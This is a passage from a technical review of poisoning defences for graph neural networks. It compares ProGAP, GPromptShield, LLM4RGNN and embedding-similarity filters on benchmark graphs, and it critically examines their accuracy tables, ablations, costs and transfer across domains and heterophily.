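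Some entries look like copying errors. The detector trained on the product network Computers has the same result, 73.97 ± 1.12, on CiteSeer under Metattack at 50% and on Cora under GraD at 50%. If correct, the CiteSeer figure would mean that the detector did better at 50% than at 25% (70.65) or on the clean graph (73.15). The same detector has 76.18 ± 1.49 under Metattack at 50% on both PubMed and Cora-ML. Jaccard filtering and GNNGuard also share a result, 70.59 ± 1.50, on PubMed under Metattack at 25%. None of these entries changes the number of wins or affects the table above, but they are a reason to repeat the experiments independently.

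ProGAP's lead over GPR-GAE may also look larger than it is. On clean CiteSeer, GPR-GAE scored 8 points below a plain GCN here, but only 0.3 points below one in the tests by Lee and Park, who designed it for attacks after training. Poisoning cannot explain the gap, since both graphs were clean. The different division of nodes or poor tuning may have lowered GPR-GAE's score here.

Without PA-GNN, the comparison includes no competing defence that uses a second graph, so it cannot separate the benefit of a clean source graph from the benefit of ProGAP's design.

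### Which parts matter

Xue and colleagues removed one component at a time from the version trained on PubMed. The table gives accuracy in percent under Metattack at a rate of 25%.

| Variant | Cora | CiteSeer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ProGAP | 77.41 | 70.92 | 78.62 | 83.64 |
| No structural score | 62.83 | 62.91 | 67.74 | 78.45 |
| No similarity score | 65.71 | 64.72 | 65.92 | 79.39 |
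| No trained balance between the scores | 75.57 | 70.50 | 77.40 | 83.77 |
| No additional labels | 77.08 | 70.23 | 78.08 | 83.26 |
| No similarity prompt | 75.07 | 68.52 | 76.06 | 82.40 |
| No degree prompt | 74.55 | 70.86 | 73.71 | 83.26 |

The detector matters most, and it needs both scores. Without the structural score, ProGAP relies on feature similarity and does about as well on Cora as Jaccard filtering, which reached 64.6%. Without the similarity score, it does only slightly better. Using both scores gains almost 12 points over using the structural score alone.

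Part of that gain may come from the threshold for removing edges. Cosine similarity is low between documents that share few words, even when the edge between them is genuine, so a threshold that suits the combined score could remove far too many edges when similarity is used alone. Xue and colleagues do not say whether they adjusted the threshold for each variant.

The prompts have a smaller and less consistent effect. Removing the degree prompt lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points on CiteSeer but by 4.9 points on Cora-ML. The similarity prompt mattered more under GraD, where removing it lowered accuracy on Cora from 76.9% to 69.9%, though the standard deviation was more than 4 points. Xue and colleagues also report that their prompts worked better than GPF's single prompt for all nodes, and that the detector generally did worse with no prompts.

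### Running time

ProGAP took 4.1 seconds on Cora, 5.2 on CiteSeer, 5.9 on Cora-ML and 10.1 on PubMed. The claimed speed-up of up to 2.2 times is relative to HANG-quad, which took 22.9 seconds on PubMed. GADC took 13.1 seconds on PubMed, so ProGAP was only 1.3 times as fast as its quickest competitor on that graph. GCN-SVD was slightly faster than ProGAP on CiteSeer but took 170 seconds on PubMed.

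These times probably leave out training the detector, because Xue and colleagues attribute the time saved to not having to repeat the attack and the training on every graph. A defender with many graphs to protect would do that work once for all of them, but for a single graph the advantage could disappear.

### Protecting prompts from poisoned graphs

ProGAP takes much of its prompt design from GPromptShield (Song et al., 2025), which addresses a different problem. GPromptShield's users freeze a GNN trained on clean graphs and train prompts to adapt it to a new graph with only a few labels. If the new graph is poisoned, the prompts learn from corrupted data, and freezing the GNN offers little protection.

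In Song and colleagues' tests with five labelled nodes per class, Metattack at a rate of 25% reduced the accuracy of a GNN with GPF's prompt on Cora from 66.7% to 38.8%. GPromptShield has two remedies. One adds separate prompts to low-degree nodes, to nodes unlike their neighbours, and to the endpoints of edges that GOOD-AT's detectors flag. Its accuracy was 62.5% both before and after the attack. The other obtains extra labels from a network that ignores edges, and its accuracy was 68.9% before the attack and 68.3% after. On CiteSeer, both remedies were more accurate than GPF under the attack but at least 10 percentage points less accurate on the clean graph.

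ProGAP uses the degree prompt, the similarity prompt and the extra labels, and adds the transferable detector. The extra labels contributed less than a point to ProGAP in every test above, perhaps because it started with more true labels. The degree prompt was also unreliable in GPromptShield, where removing it raised accuracy in two of eight tests and lowered it by up to 3.2 points in the others. ProGAP was not compared with GPromptShield, its closest predecessor, so the benefit of the new detector over GPromptShield is unknown.

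Song and colleagues also offer a proof that suitable prompts exist. It concerns a one-layer GNN without a nonlinear function, $f(A,X) = (A + (1+\epsilon)I)XW$, and an attack that changes $A$ to $A + \Delta A$. A matrix of prompts $P$, with one row per node, restores the original output if

$$\left(A + \Delta A + (1+\epsilon)I\right)P = -\Delta A\, X.$$

This has a solution whenever the matrix in brackets has an inverse, but the solution generally gives every node its own vector, while GPromptShield has only three vectors for the whole graph. To cover that case, the proof inverts a matrix with one row per node and one column per prompt, which is possible only if there are as many prompts as nodes. The proof therefore does not establish that a few shared prompts, such as ProGAP's two, can undo an attack.

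Zhang, Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting*, object that GPromptShield finds corrupted parts of a graph with hand-made rules, which subtle attacks can evade. The objection also applies to ProGAP's rules for choosing nodes, but not to its trained detector. Zhang, Jiang and Tang instead alternate between attacking the graph's edges and features and training the prompts to withstand the attack. *Attribute-guided Dynamic Prompt Learning for Graph Neural Networks* describes a method that replaces shared prompts with a separate prompt for each node, computed from that node's features. This comes closer to what the equation above requires.

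## Language models that judge edges from text

ProGAP's detector has to work with feature vectors whose entries can stand for different words in different graphs. Text avoids this problem because a sentence means the same thing in every graph. LLM4RGNN, the defence by Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model to rate how relevant two linked papers are to each other, based on their titles and abstracts. It removes the edges with low ratings and adds edges between papers that seem closely related.

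### Training a local judge

Like PA-GNN and ProGAP, LLM4RGNN learns from a clean graph that the defender attacks. This auxiliary graph is TAPE-Arxiv23, a citation network with 46,198 papers and 78,548 edges. Zhang and colleagues attacked it with Metattack, Nettack and Minmax, the min-max version of the projected gradient attack. They used the inserted edges as examples of adversarial edges and the deleted ones as examples of genuine edges. Because attacks delete few edges, they added a sample of untouched edges to the genuine examples to balance the two groups.

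GPT-4 then rated each pair of papers. It was told that attackers add irrelevant edges and remove relevant ones, and was told to write an analysis of about 100 words and give a score from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 6 (directly relevant). For example, it gave a 1 to a paper on managing electricity in smart buildings paired with one on hiding sound in images, and a 6 to two papers on unsupervised machine translation.

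Zhang and colleagues did not tell GPT-4 which edges were adversarial, and it made mistakes, so they kept a rating only if it agreed with the known answer (1 to 3 for an inserted edge and 4 to 6 for a genuine one). They also tried giving GPT-4 the answer and prompting it for a matching score and explanation. With 7,500 examples, this lowered the final accuracy slightly, from 81.0% to 80.8% on Cora and from 73.1% to 72.2% on CiteSeer. GPT-4 may have based its explanations on the answer, which is not available on a new graph.

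The defender fine-tunes a smaller language model on the full training set of 26,518 rated edges so that it produces similar analyses and scores. This model runs on the defender's own computer. The main experiments used Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion parameters.

### Removing and adding edges

On a new graph, the local model gives every existing edge $e$ a rating $r_e$, and the defence deletes the edge if $r_e \le \beta$. Against Metattack at a rate of 20%, the best threshold was $\beta = 4$, which kept only edges rated 5 or 6. Zhang and colleagues used validation nodes to choose the threshold. They chose from 2, 3 or 4 for poisoned graphs but apparently only from 1 or 2 for clean ones, to avoid deleting too many edges. A real defender would not know which range to use, because they would not know whether the graph was poisoned.

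The local model is too slow to rate every unconnected pair, so a small neural network looks for missing edges. A sentence encoder first turns each node's text into a vector $h_i$. The network then learns to predict the local model's ratings of the target graph's own edges:

$$\hat{y}_{ij} = \text{MLP}\left([h_i \,\|\, h_j]\right), \qquad y_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_{ij} > 4 \\ 0 & \text{if } r_{ij} \le 4. \end{cases}$$

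If there are too few low-rated edges to learn from, the method also trains on pairs of nodes with very dissimilar texts. After training, it connects each node to at most $K$ new neighbours, choosing those with the highest predictions above a threshold $\gamma$. Zhang and colleagues tried values of $K$ from 1 to 9 and of $\gamma$ from 0.91 to 0.99, and the choice made little difference.

A poisoned graph has no labels to show which edges are adversarial, and this procedure supplies them. GOOD-AT and GPR-GAE treat every edge already in the graph as genuine, whereas LLM4RGNN labels each edge from text, which an attack on edges does not change.

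### Accuracy under Metattack

The table gives a GCN's accuracy in percent under Metattack at a rate of 20%. The Arxiv and Products graphs are samples of about 14,000 papers and 12,000 products from larger networks, because Metattack cannot handle the full graphs. The last column gives the best accuracy among four competing defences: Pro-GNN, HANG-quad, STABLE and GraphEdit. STABLE refines the graph using node representations learned without labels, and GraphEdit also uses a language model to edit edges.

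| Graph | No defence | LLM4RGNN | LLM4RGNN, clean graph | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 57.4 | 81.4 | 84.1 | 78.7 (STABLE) |
| CiteSeer | 58.7 | 74.1 | 74.2 | 70.0 (HANG-quad) |
| PubMed | 52.1 | 85.0 | 86.2 | 84.9 (HANG-quad) |
| Arxiv sample | 34.0 | 69.2 | 68.2 | 58.2 (STABLE) |
| Products sample | 57.6 | 76.6 | 79.0 | 72.2 (STABLE) |

LLM4RGNN recovered most of the lost accuracy on every graph. It beat the best competitor by 11 points on the Arxiv sample, the graph most like its training material, but by almost nothing on PubMed. The comparison favours LLM4RGNN because it also used the texts, while STABLE, HANG-quad and Pro-GNN had only simple features, such as word counts. GraphEdit used the texts too, but it was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary graphs, and it trailed LLM4RGNN by 2.6 to 7.6 points on the three graphs it could process.

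The defence also worked against Nettack. When Nettack made five changes to each target node, the defence raised a GCN's accuracy on the targets from 55.1% to 84.1% on Cora and from 74.3% to 86.0% on CiteSeer. The targets all had more than ten neighbours, so they were easier to protect than most nodes.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues trained a GCN on a poisoned part of Cora and then used it to classify new nodes on a clean graph. Purifying the training graph raised accuracy from 61.6% to 82.7%. The clean graph had no false edges, so the gain must come from better weights.

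### Which language model does the judging

Zhang and colleagues compared six language models on the same poisoned graphs, again with Metattack at 20%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the edges without tuning, while the four local models were first tuned on GPT-4's ratings. The table lists the number of adversarial edges left after removal, the GCN's accuracy at that point, and its accuracy after the predictor also added edges.

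| Judge | Cora, left | Cora, removal only | Cora, full | CiteSeer, left | CiteSeer, removal only | CiteSeer, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 57.4 | – | 845 | 58.7 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 186 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 231 | 66.7 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 79.8 | 81.8 | 73 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| Llama2-7B, tuned | 156 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 203 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| Llama2-13B, tuned | 132 | 79.0 | 81.4 | 93 | 70.8 | 72.8 |
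| Llama3-8B, tuned | 107 | 79.2 | 81.7 | 91 | 70.9 | 74.1 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 102 | 78.7 | 81.4 | 92 | 71.1 | 74.1 |

GPT-4 found the most adversarial edges without seeing any examples from the attacked auxiliary graph. LLM4RGNN therefore relies mainly on GPT-4's general ability to tell whether two texts are related, and uses the auxiliary graph to pass that ability on to a cheaper local model. This is a major difference from PA-GNN and ProGAP, which learn about adversarial edges only from auxiliary graphs. The comparison includes no untuned local model, so it does not show how much the tuning adds.

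The number of adversarial edges left in the graph is only a rough guide to accuracy. On Cora, Llama2-7B left 54 more than Mistral-7B, yet the GCN was equally accurate with either model. Mistral-7B may also have removed more genuine edges. Zhang and colleagues report how many adversarial edges the defence removed but not how many genuine ones, so the share of correct removals is unknown.

All six language models date from 2024 or earlier. Stronger models generally did better in this comparison, so current models would probably judge edges more accurately.

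### Cost

Rating the 26,518 training edges with GPT-4 cost $247, but a set of 5,000 that cost $47 was enough to beat the earlier defences. Tuning the local model took less than nine hours, and a defender needs to do it only once.

Zhang and colleagues justify the local model by estimating that GPT-4 would cost $9.72 million to judge every pair of nodes in PubMed. But removing edges requires rating only those that exist. At the price they paid, a little under one cent per edge, GPT-4 could judge all of the roughly 53,000 edges in the poisoned PubMed graph for about $500, and those in Cora for about $60. For a single graph of this size, a defender could reasonably use GPT-4 directly instead of tuning a local model. A local model becomes worthwhile for large graphs, many graphs, or texts that the defender cannot send to an outside company.

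The local model took about 0.7 seconds to rate each edge. Rating PubMed's edges one at a time would take more than nine hours, but Zhang and colleagues rated many at once, which kept the processing time in each main experiment below 90 minutes. The full Arxiv network, with 169,343 nodes and 1.17 million edges, took about seven hours. To make this feasible, they limited the edge predictor to the 2,000 most similar nodes for each node.

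### Repair or a new graph

On Cora and CiteSeer, most of the benefit came from removing edges. With Mistral-7B, removal alone accounted for 21 of the 24 points gained on Cora and 12 of the 15 on CiteSeer. Adding edges contributed about three points on each dataset, compared with less than one point on the clean graphs.

The number of edges the predictor adds depends on its settings and has little to do with the damage done by the attacker. On CiteSeer, Metattack used all 845 changes allowed by a 20% budget to insert edges, so there were no deleted edges to restore. The predictor still added 7,215 edges to a graph that originally had 4,225. When the budget was 5%, or about 211 changes, it added 12,464.

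On PubMed, the predictor added 97,057 edges at the 20% rate, or almost five per node, to a graph that originally had 44,338. Even if the defence removed no genuine edges, about two-thirds of the edges in the final graph were new. The predictor selects neighbours for each node separately, so this count may include some pairs twice. If it included every pair twice, new edges would still make up half of the edges in the final graph.

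These additions may explain how accuracy on PubMed recovered although the local model missed 43% of the adversarial edges. Adversarial edges made up about 16% of the poisoned graph. Removal alone would have reduced their share to about 8%, and the additions lowered it to about 3%. In a GCN, diluting adversarial edges in this way has much the same effect as removing more of them. On this graph, LLM4RGNN is therefore better described as building a new graph from text than repairing the old one.

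The PubMed results also show that such a graph does not always require a language model. Zhang and colleagues tested SimP-GCN, which supplements the given edges with links between nodes that have similar features. With only word-based features and no purification, its accuracy on PubMed stayed above 85% under Metattack at 20%, which was at least as high as that of a GCN with LLM4RGNN. But on the Arxiv sample, SimP-GCN's accuracy fell to 37%, so the language model made a large difference there.

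Zhang and colleagues do not report training a GCN only on the added edges, which would show how much the original graph still contributes. The result would matter mainly to a defender who needs to know which links are real, rather than one who only wants correct labels. The graph cannot serve as a citation record because 97,000 of its links are not real citations.

*Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) goes further with RTA, a method that retrieves useful context for each node instead of relying on the node's given neighbours. Under an evasion attack that changed edges at test time, RTA was 57% to 85% accurate on four product networks, while the accuracy of ordinary GNNs collapsed. The attack came after training, so the result does not show how RTA would perform if it were trained on a poisoned graph.

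### Filtering by the similarity of embeddings

A defender can also use a language model only to embed text. Ma and colleagues embed each node's text, compute the cosine similarity between the two ends of every edge, and delete the edges below a threshold. This works like Jaccard filtering, but with features that capture meaning. It also takes less compute than LLM4RGNN because the language model runs once per node instead of once per edge. Embedding PubMed's text with a seven-billion-parameter model took about an hour on a consumer graphics card.

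They tested the filter with embeddings from TAPE and from E5-Large. In TAPE, GPT-3.5 writes an explanation and a likely label for each text, and a smaller model, fine-tuned on the original texts and GPT-3.5's output, produces the embedding. E5-Large is a text-embedding model with 300 million parameters, which they also fine-tuned. The table gives accuracy in percent under Metattack at 20%. It also includes GraphSAGE, the most robust GNN in their tests, without the filter.

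| Graph | TAPE, GCN | TAPE, GCN with filter | TAPE, GraphSAGE | E5, GCN | E5, GCN with filter | E5, GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 78.0 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 80.6 | 81.7 | 81.6 |
| PubMed | 84.9 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 84.7 | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| Products sample | 84.3 | 86.3 | 85.9 | 83.2 | 84.3 | 84.7 |
| Tape-arxiv23 sample | 71.3 | 74.9 | 73.7 | 70.0 | 73.1 | 71.9 |

The filter raised the GCN's accuracy in seven of the eight cases, by more than nine points on PubMed. With the filter and TAPE, the GCN was more accurate on three of the poisoned graphs than it had been on the clean ones. The filter helped even more against DICE at a rate of 40%, raising accuracy on Tape-arxiv23 from 67.1% to 74.7% with TAPE.

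These embeddings already come close to solving the classification task. On PubMed, the fine-tuned embeddings form tight clusters that match the classes, while word-based features hardly cluster. Two nodes with similar embeddings therefore usually belong to the same class, and the filter removes edges between classes whether or not an attacker added them. That would explain how accuracy can rise above its clean-graph level. GraphSAGE did almost as well without any filter, with a difference of less than half a point on three of the four graphs. A defender with such embeddings may gain as much from changing the GNN as from purifying the graph.

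Ma and colleagues compared the filter with SimP-GCN and RGCN, but not with LLM4RGNN. SimP-GCN may have been poorly tuned, since its accuracy on Cora under DICE at 40% was 40.4%, compared with 74.4% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The two papers' results for their own defences are also hard to compare, because they use different features and Metattack did much less damage in the newer experiments. It is therefore still unclear whether a language model that reads both texts together judges edges better than a simple comparison of embeddings.

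The filter's main weakness is its threshold. Ma and colleagues found that the best threshold depends on the graph and is usually lower for graphs with high homophily. The defender has to estimate it from a graph whose homophily the attack has already reduced.

In *ZeroGAR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that classify nodes in a new graph without further training, and attacked the graph's edges at test time. Neither Jaccard filtering with a fixed threshold of 0.5 nor GNNGuard helped consistently on Cora and CiteSeer, and both sometimes lowered accuracy. The researchers suggest that similarity rules may not carry over between graphs. The threshold may also have been too strict, since the original Jaccard filter deleted only edges with a similarity of zero.

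### Papers the models may already know

A language model trained on the test papers may have memorised their reference lists as well as their class labels. It might then identify a genuine edge from a memorised citation between the two papers. This would not help with papers written after the model was trained.

The embedding filter's results suggest that a model can identify bad edges from text without this kind of memory. The filter restored accuracy on TAPE-Arxiv23, which contains papers from 2023 or later, although GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021. Whether LLM4RGNN can do the same is still unknown, because it used TAPE-Arxiv23 for training and was tested only on older graphs. A better test would use papers newer than the training data of both GPT-4 and the local model.

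### The need for informative text

LLM4RGNN cannot work on graphs without text, such as a network of bank transfers that records only amounts and dates. The survey *Trustworthy GNNs with LLMs* (Xue, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a general limitation of methods that combine GNNs with language models. Short texts could also be a problem. In the datasets used for *ZeroGAR*, Instagram profiles average 32 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 190 for papers in Cora.

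This approach also requires text that explains why genuine edges exist. GPT-4 is instructed to treat irrelevant edges as malicious, which makes sense for citations. But friends can have unrelated profiles, and customers often buy unrelated products together. On such graphs, a language model could judge relevance perfectly and still delete many genuine edges.

Random errors in the text did little harm. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the edges and also replaced text at random, at rates of 10% to 40%, LLM4RGNN's accuracy changed by less than two points. Misleading text could be more harmful. In *ZeroGAR*, another language model rewrote some of the nodes' texts to suggest a wrong class. Classifiers built on language models lost about 20% of their accuracy on average, compared with about 3% when the attack changed edges. Classifiers built on GNNs lost 8% when the attack changed text and 18%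 when it changed edges. Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, found a similar trade-off in experiments that also included poisoning, and proposed a defence, SFT-auto, to protect against both kinds of attack with one model.

None of these experiments tested a model that judges edges against misleading text. An attacker who controls a fake account or product page can often choose both its text and its links, and could write text that fits the links. In LLM4RGNN's test against an informed attacker, the attacker chooses only the edges.

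## When the target graph or the attack differs from the training material

Tang and colleagues ask for auxiliary graphs from a domain similar to the target's. Their paper gives no measure of similarity, and neither do the ProGAP and LLM4RGNN papers, so a defender cannot tell in advance whether a clean graph is similar enough.

### What a similar domain has to share

An edge detector scores each edge and removes those below a threshold. Suppose the score is the cosine similarity of the two nodes' features. In the training graph, genuine edges average 0.3 and adversarial ones 0.05, so a threshold of 0.15 works well. If the averages in the target graph are 0.9 and 0.8, the detector removes almost nothing, but the defender can raise the threshold. If both averages are 0.3, no threshold separates them. Transfer depends mainly on whether genuine and adversarial edges still differ in the same way,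 and a uniform shift in the scores matters less.

Feature space, degree distribution, homophily and the meaning of the labels all affect how well a detector trained on clean graphs works on a different target graph. The table describes five graphs that Zhu and colleagues used. FB100 is a network of Facebook friendships, and Snap is a network of patent citations.

| Graph | Features per node | Classes | Average degree | Homophily ratio |
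|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1,433 | 7 | 4.1 | 0.80 |
| CiteSeer | 3,703 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.74 |
| PubMed | 500 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.80 |
| FB100 | 1,193 | 2 | 77.5 | 0.53 |
| Snap | 269 | 5 | 5.3 | 0.13 |

No two of these graphs have the same number of features, so a defender cannot use PA-GNN on any pair of them without changing its design. LLM4RGNN avoids this problem by taking text as input.

A false neighbour has less influence on a node with 77 genuine neighbours than on a node with four. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, attacks made undefended GNNs misclassify only 5% to 28% of high-degree targets. A detector trained on a sparse citation network has been trained mostly on false edges at nodes with few neighbours, so it may not detect the changes that harm a dense graph.

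Cora and Snap show why the meaning of the labels matters. Both are citation networks, but Cora's classes are research topics, while Snap's are the periods in which the patents were granted. Cora is homophilous because papers mostly cite papers on the same topic, whereas Snap is strongly heterophilous because patents mostly cite older patents. This difference would mislead a detector that relies on predicted classes, but not necessarily one that compares texts, because a patent usually resembles the patents it cites, whatever their dates.

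### How many adversarial edges LLM4RGNN removes

The most direct evidence on a change of domain comes from LLM4RGNN, whose local language model learned to rate edges using computer science papers on arXiv. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' figures for the percentage of adversarial edges it removed from five other graphs. The graphs were poisoned with Metattack, which had supplied some of the model's training examples, and with DICE, which had not.

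| Target graph | Metattack 5% | Metattack 10% | Metattack 20% | DICE 10% | DICE 20% | DICE 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arxiv sample | 95.5 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 96.7 | 96.3 | 95.9 |
| Cora | 89.3 | 88.6 | 90.3 | 87.8 | 86.1 | 88.9 |
| CiteSeer | 85.8 | 87.0 | 89.1 | 91.1 | 93.6 | 91.7 |
| Products sample | 65.2 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 94.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| PubMed | 63.2 | 61.1 | 56.9 | 53.7 | 51.3 | 53.6 |

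Under Metattack, detection rates fall as the graphs become less like the training material. The model did best on other arXiv papers, slightly worse on the computer science papers in Cora and CiteSeer, and much worse on medical papers and products. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model tuned for the target's domain would detect more adversarial edges.

The DICE results do not fit this pattern. Products are further from arXiv papers than medical articles are, yet the model removed about 94% of the edges DICE added to the product graph and only about half of those it added to PubMed. The range of topics within each graph may explain this better than its distance from arXiv. All of PubMed's papers are about diabetes, and its classes are kinds of diabetes, so a careful reader could call two papers from different classes related. The product graph has 47 categories, and two products from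 different categories often have nothing in common.

This explanation also suggests why Metattack's edges were harder to detect on the product graph. DICE uses the true labels and always joins products from different categories. Metattack must guess most labels and selects edges for their effect on a classifier, so it may have joined more products that are related or even in the same category. Zhang and colleagues do not report which categories its edges joined, so this is speculative.

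All these comparisons are complicated by LLM4RGNN's adjustable threshold, because a lower threshold removes fewer adversarial edges even if the ratings are equally good. Zhang and colleagues do not report the threshold used for each removal rate, so different thresholds could explain part of the gap between graphs, or between Metattack and DICE on the product graph.

The rates are also reported without the share of genuine edges wrongly removed. On PubMed, the model removed 57% of the adversarial edges added by Metattack at 20%, but deleting 57% of all the graph's edges at random would, on average, do the same. The model probably did much better than random, but how much better can't be determined without the missing figure.

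It is also unclear whether tuning on arXiv papers caused the low rates on PubMed, because Zhang and colleagues compared the local models with GPT-4 only on Cora and CiteSeer. GPT-4 had no tuning on arXiv edges, so if it missed as many adversarial edges on PubMed, the cause would be the graph's narrow subject rather than the training domain.

Accuracy after purification is a poor measure of how well detection transfers. With DICE at 40%, LLM4RGNN missed almost half of the adversarial edges on PubMed but still raised a GCN's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.9%. On the product graph, where it missed few, accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 66.3% to 77.0%. LLM4RGNN also adds many edges, which dilute the effect of the adversarial edges it misses.

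### ProGAP with three different source graphs

Xue and colleagues trained ProGAP's edge detector separately on PubMed and on Computers and Photo, two networks of products sold together. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent on two citation networks.

| Target and attack | GCN, no defence | Trained on PubMed | Trained on Computers | Trained on Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer, clean | 73.2 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 70.7 |
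| CiteSeer, Metattack 25% | 57.5 | 70.9 | 70.7 | 68.4 |
| CiteSeer, GraD 25% | 53.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 67.9 |
| CiteSeer, GraD 50% | 38.3 | 68.7 | 68.6 | 65.2 |
| Cora-ML, clean | 83.9 | 82.0 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| Cora-ML, Metattack 25% | 60.0 | 78.6 | 78.3 | 78.2 |
| Cora-ML, GraD 25% | 50.1 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Cora-ML, GraD 50% | 29.8 | 75.9 | 78.5 | 77.0 |

All three detectors protected both Cora and CiteSeer. The detector trained on PubMed was no better overall than the one trained on Computers, even though PubMed is also a citation network. The detector trained on Photo was the weakest on CiteSeer in every setting, and on Cora it was two to four points behind the one trained on PubMed in most settings. Computers and Photo are both product networks, so the kind of network is a poor guide to how well a source will work. Photo is smaller than Computers, and its size may matter more than its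 subject.

On the clean CiteSeer graph, the detector trained on Photo was 2.4 points behind the one trained on PubMed, and it was 2.6 points behind on average over the six attacked versions. On Cora, the gap was about three points with or without an attack. A clean graph has no adversarial edges to miss, so the detector trained on Photo most likely did worse because it removed more genuine edges.

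Accuracy on a clean graph is therefore a rough measure of the harm done by false alarms. ProGAP was 0 to 2.5 points less accurate than a GCN on clean CiteSeer and about two points less accurate on clean Cora-ML. On clean PubMed, it was 0.6 to 1.4 points more accurate than the GCN with all three detectors. It may still have raised false alarms there, because nodes can lose many genuine neighbours without changing a GCN's predictions, removing genuine edges between classes can even help the GCN, and ProGAP also trains on extra labels. As with the base rates discussed earlier, the number of edges wrongly removed could be large even when accuracy hardly changes.

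### Graphs in which genuine neighbours differ

Heterophily is the hardest case for a detector that treats dissimilarity as a sign of an attack. The table uses figures from Zhu and colleagues to compare the genuine edges and the effective Nettack insertions that a hypothetical detector would flag if it classified every node correctly and flagged every edge between nodes of different classes.

| Graph | Genuine edges flagged | Nettack's insertions flagged |
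|---|---|---|
| Cora | 20% | 100% |
| PubMed | 20% | 100% |
| CiteSeer | 26% | 100% |
| FB100 | 47% | 50% |
| Snap | 87% | 65% |

The detector would do little better than chance on FB100. It would do worse than chance on Snap, because adversarial edges there are less likely than genuine ones to join nodes of different classes.

Zhu and colleagues' theory explains how this can happen. For the same simplified two-layer GNN as in their result on homophilous graphs, they proved that an effective change can also connect two nodes of the same class, provided that both have many neighbours and homophily is very low. With $|Y|$ classes, a target of degree $d > |Y| - 2$ and a correctly classified second node of degree $d_a$, the condition is

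$$d_a \ge \frac{(d+2)(|Y|-1)}{d-|Y|+2} \quad \text{and} \quad h < \frac{d_a(d-|Y|+2)-(d+2)(|Y|-1)}{(d+1)\,|Y|\,d_a},$$

where $h$ is the share of each node's neighbours that belong to its own class. With five classes and a target with ten neighbours, the second node needs at least seven. If it has 20, $h$ must be below about 0.08. In that case, connecting the target to its own class does harm and connecting it to another class does not.

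In practice, Nettack avoided this case. On FB100 and Snap, it nearly always used nodes with one or two neighbours, and its same-class edges came from nodes that the GCN had misclassified. A detector based on predicted classes would therefore still flag every edge Nettack inserted, but would also flag many genuine edges.

Experiments with fixed defences show how much this can reduce accuracy. Zhu and colleagues poisoned each graph with Nettack, allowing as many changes per target as it had neighbours. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the targets, with accuracy on the clean graph in brackets. The last row combines GraphSAGE with the simplified adjacency matrix of GCN-SVD.

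| Model | Cora | CiteSeer | FB100 | Snap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 18.3 (82.8) | 20.6 (72.8) | 0.0 (56.1) | 2.2 (30.6) |
| GNNGuard | 58.3 (77.2) | 59.4 (67.8) | 0.6 (67.2) | 9.4 (28.3) |
| GCN-SVD | 53.3 (75.6) | 28.9 (59.4) | 41.7 (50.6) | 25.0 (27.8) |
| GraphSAGE with SVD | 71.7 (77.2) | 67.8 (70.0) | 60.0 (60.0) | 26.7 (27.2) |

GNNGuard, which relies on feature similarity between nodes, beat GCN-SVD on the two homophilous graphs but failed on the other two. On FB100, it classified only one of 180 targets correctly. GCN-SVD, which uses only the graph's broad structure to identify edges that do not fit, lost much less accuracy. This suggests that structural clues remain more useful than similarity when homophily changes. The Snap results are weak evidence for this, because even the clean accuracies are not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five equal classes.

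The failure also depends on the kind of attack. When Metattack changed 20% of the edges in FB100, GNNGuard's accuracy over the whole test set fell only from 65.7% to 60.9%. The targeted attack was far more concentrated, because it could make as many changes as the target node had neighbours, and a node in FB100 has 77 on average.

Ngo and colleagues judge defences under heterophily more favourably. Across the defended models in their benchmark, attacks caused misclassification rates of 16% to 23% on Chameleon and Squirrel, two networks of Wikipedia articles, compared with 20% to 41% on the homophilous graphs. But these rates count only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack, and do not show how few those may be. A defence can also achieve a low rate by ignoring the graph, as GNNGuard did when it deleted every edge in Chameleon.

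RUNG, which limits the influence of outlying neighbours, was the best defence on Squirrel and Chameleon. Ngo and colleagues write that it reduced most attacks' success to about 2%, but that figure applies only to attacks made after training. When they altered one edge per target before training, RUNG misclassified 6% to 21% of the targets on Squirrel and 7% to 16% on Chameleon. They describe defence under heterophily as an open problem.

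*The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) cites research that attributes the weakness of GCNs on heterophilous graphs to a mismatch between the altered neighbourhoods and those seen in training. A detector trained on another graph faces such a mismatch even before an attack. Some methods in the handbook rebuild the graph to be more homophilous, which helps a classifier but does not identify the edges an attacker added.

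Xue and colleagues trained ProGAP's detector on a homophilous network, then tested ProGAP on Chameleon and Squirrel under Metattack at rates of 10% and 25%. They report that it was more accurate than the competing defences at both rates, and attribute this to its detector and prompts. The detector's structural score may help, as GCN-SVD's results suggest, and the labels used to train the prompts may correct some of the detector's mistakes.

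This evidence is encouraging but limited. Several of the eight competing defences assume that genuine neighbours are alike, so they are easy to beat on these graphs. The eight include neither RUNG nor a plain neural network that ignores edges. On Snap, such a network did better under Nettack than every GNN that Zhu and colleagues tested, and comparing ProGAP with one would show whether its purified graph is worth using. Xue and colleagues also list two smaller heterophilous graphs, Cornell and Wisconsin, among their datasets, but they discuss only Chameleon and Squirrel for this test.

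### From one attack to another

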